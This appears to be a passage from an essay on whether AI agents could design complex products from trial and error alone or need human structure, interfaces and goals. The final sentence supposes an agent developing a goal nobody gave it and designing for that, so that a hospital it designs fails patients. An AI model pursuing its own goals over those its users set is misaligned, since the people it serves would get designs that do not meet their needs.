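A product with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts. Testing one change to each pair in an hour-long simulation would take about 57 years if the simulations ran one after another, or a little over two days on 10,000 machines. Some problems appear only when three or more parts interact. A single score for the whole product also makes it hard to tell which of many decisions made it fail.

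AlphaProof could safely divide a hard problem into parts because Lean guaranteed that the proofs of the parts made a complete proof. Engineers rarely have such a guarantee. A processor and a battery may each pass their tests and then overheat when they share a case. Engineers therefore specify the interfaces between parts, for example by limiting how much heat the processor may give off, and leave a margin for what they have overlooked.

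These interfaces are the kind of human structure Marcus had in mind. They make learning easier because an agent can practise on one part at a time, but they may rule out the best product, much as AlphaDev's restrictions ruled out shorter sorting programs. An agent free to redesign the whole product might find a case that both cools the processor and holds the battery in place. But it would need to simulate the whole product at every step, so evaluation would again take a lot of computation.

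For now, the case for using human knowledge in designing complex systems looks stronger than the case for learning from experience, because a good division into parts saves so many trials. Learning from experience has more promise in the long run, if computing becomes cheap enough to evaluate whole systems.

### Three answers

An agent could probably design some complex systems without human demonstrations. The best candidates have fast and accurate evaluators, requirements that can be expressed as numbers, and either a valid starting design or a reward for partial success. Digital circuits come close to meeting these conditions, and PrefixRL has already demonstrated the approach on small ones. A whole aircraft or hospital lacks most of these advantages, and no experiment so far has shown that practice from random weights could make up for their absence.

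Language is a further obstacle. Ineffable expects its superlearner to rediscover language, but there is no reason to expect that language to be English. An agent that reads a client's written brief must learn English from people. Without human examples, it would need a formal specification that somebody would have to write. Technical conventions are easier to supply. An agent can't work out the thread of a standard bolt by practising alone, but an engineer can enter it as a rule.

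In principle, an agent could also learn to design without a supervised loss, by learning from rewards alone with a policy gradient and no network that predicts results. But this would make the agent less efficient without making it any more independent of people. Even AlphaZero uses a supervised loss, and so do most learned simulators, which are among the most promising ways to make trials practical.

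An agent needs people to specify the goal if its design is supposed to serve them. It can do without demonstrations, which show how to reach a goal, because it can work that out for itself with enough trials. Trials can teach it what happens when someone builds a certain pump, but not whether $3,000 is a fair price for five more years of service, unless people take part and show what they prefer.

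Sutton makes the general point himself: "Without a goal, there's no sense of right or wrong or better or worse."

Exploration without assigned tasks doesn't avoid this. In IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*, Induction Labs says that its model chose what to explore in a computer terminal and reached up to five times as many different states as a fixed policy. Even if the company's figures are accurate, people chose the terminal and decided that variety was worth having.

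People can give an agent a goal without writing a complete list of requirements, through a short request, a choice between two drafts, a set of buildings they like or complaints about the last version. An agent might also develop a goal that nobody gave it, but it would then design for that goal, and a hospital it designed might not serve patients well.
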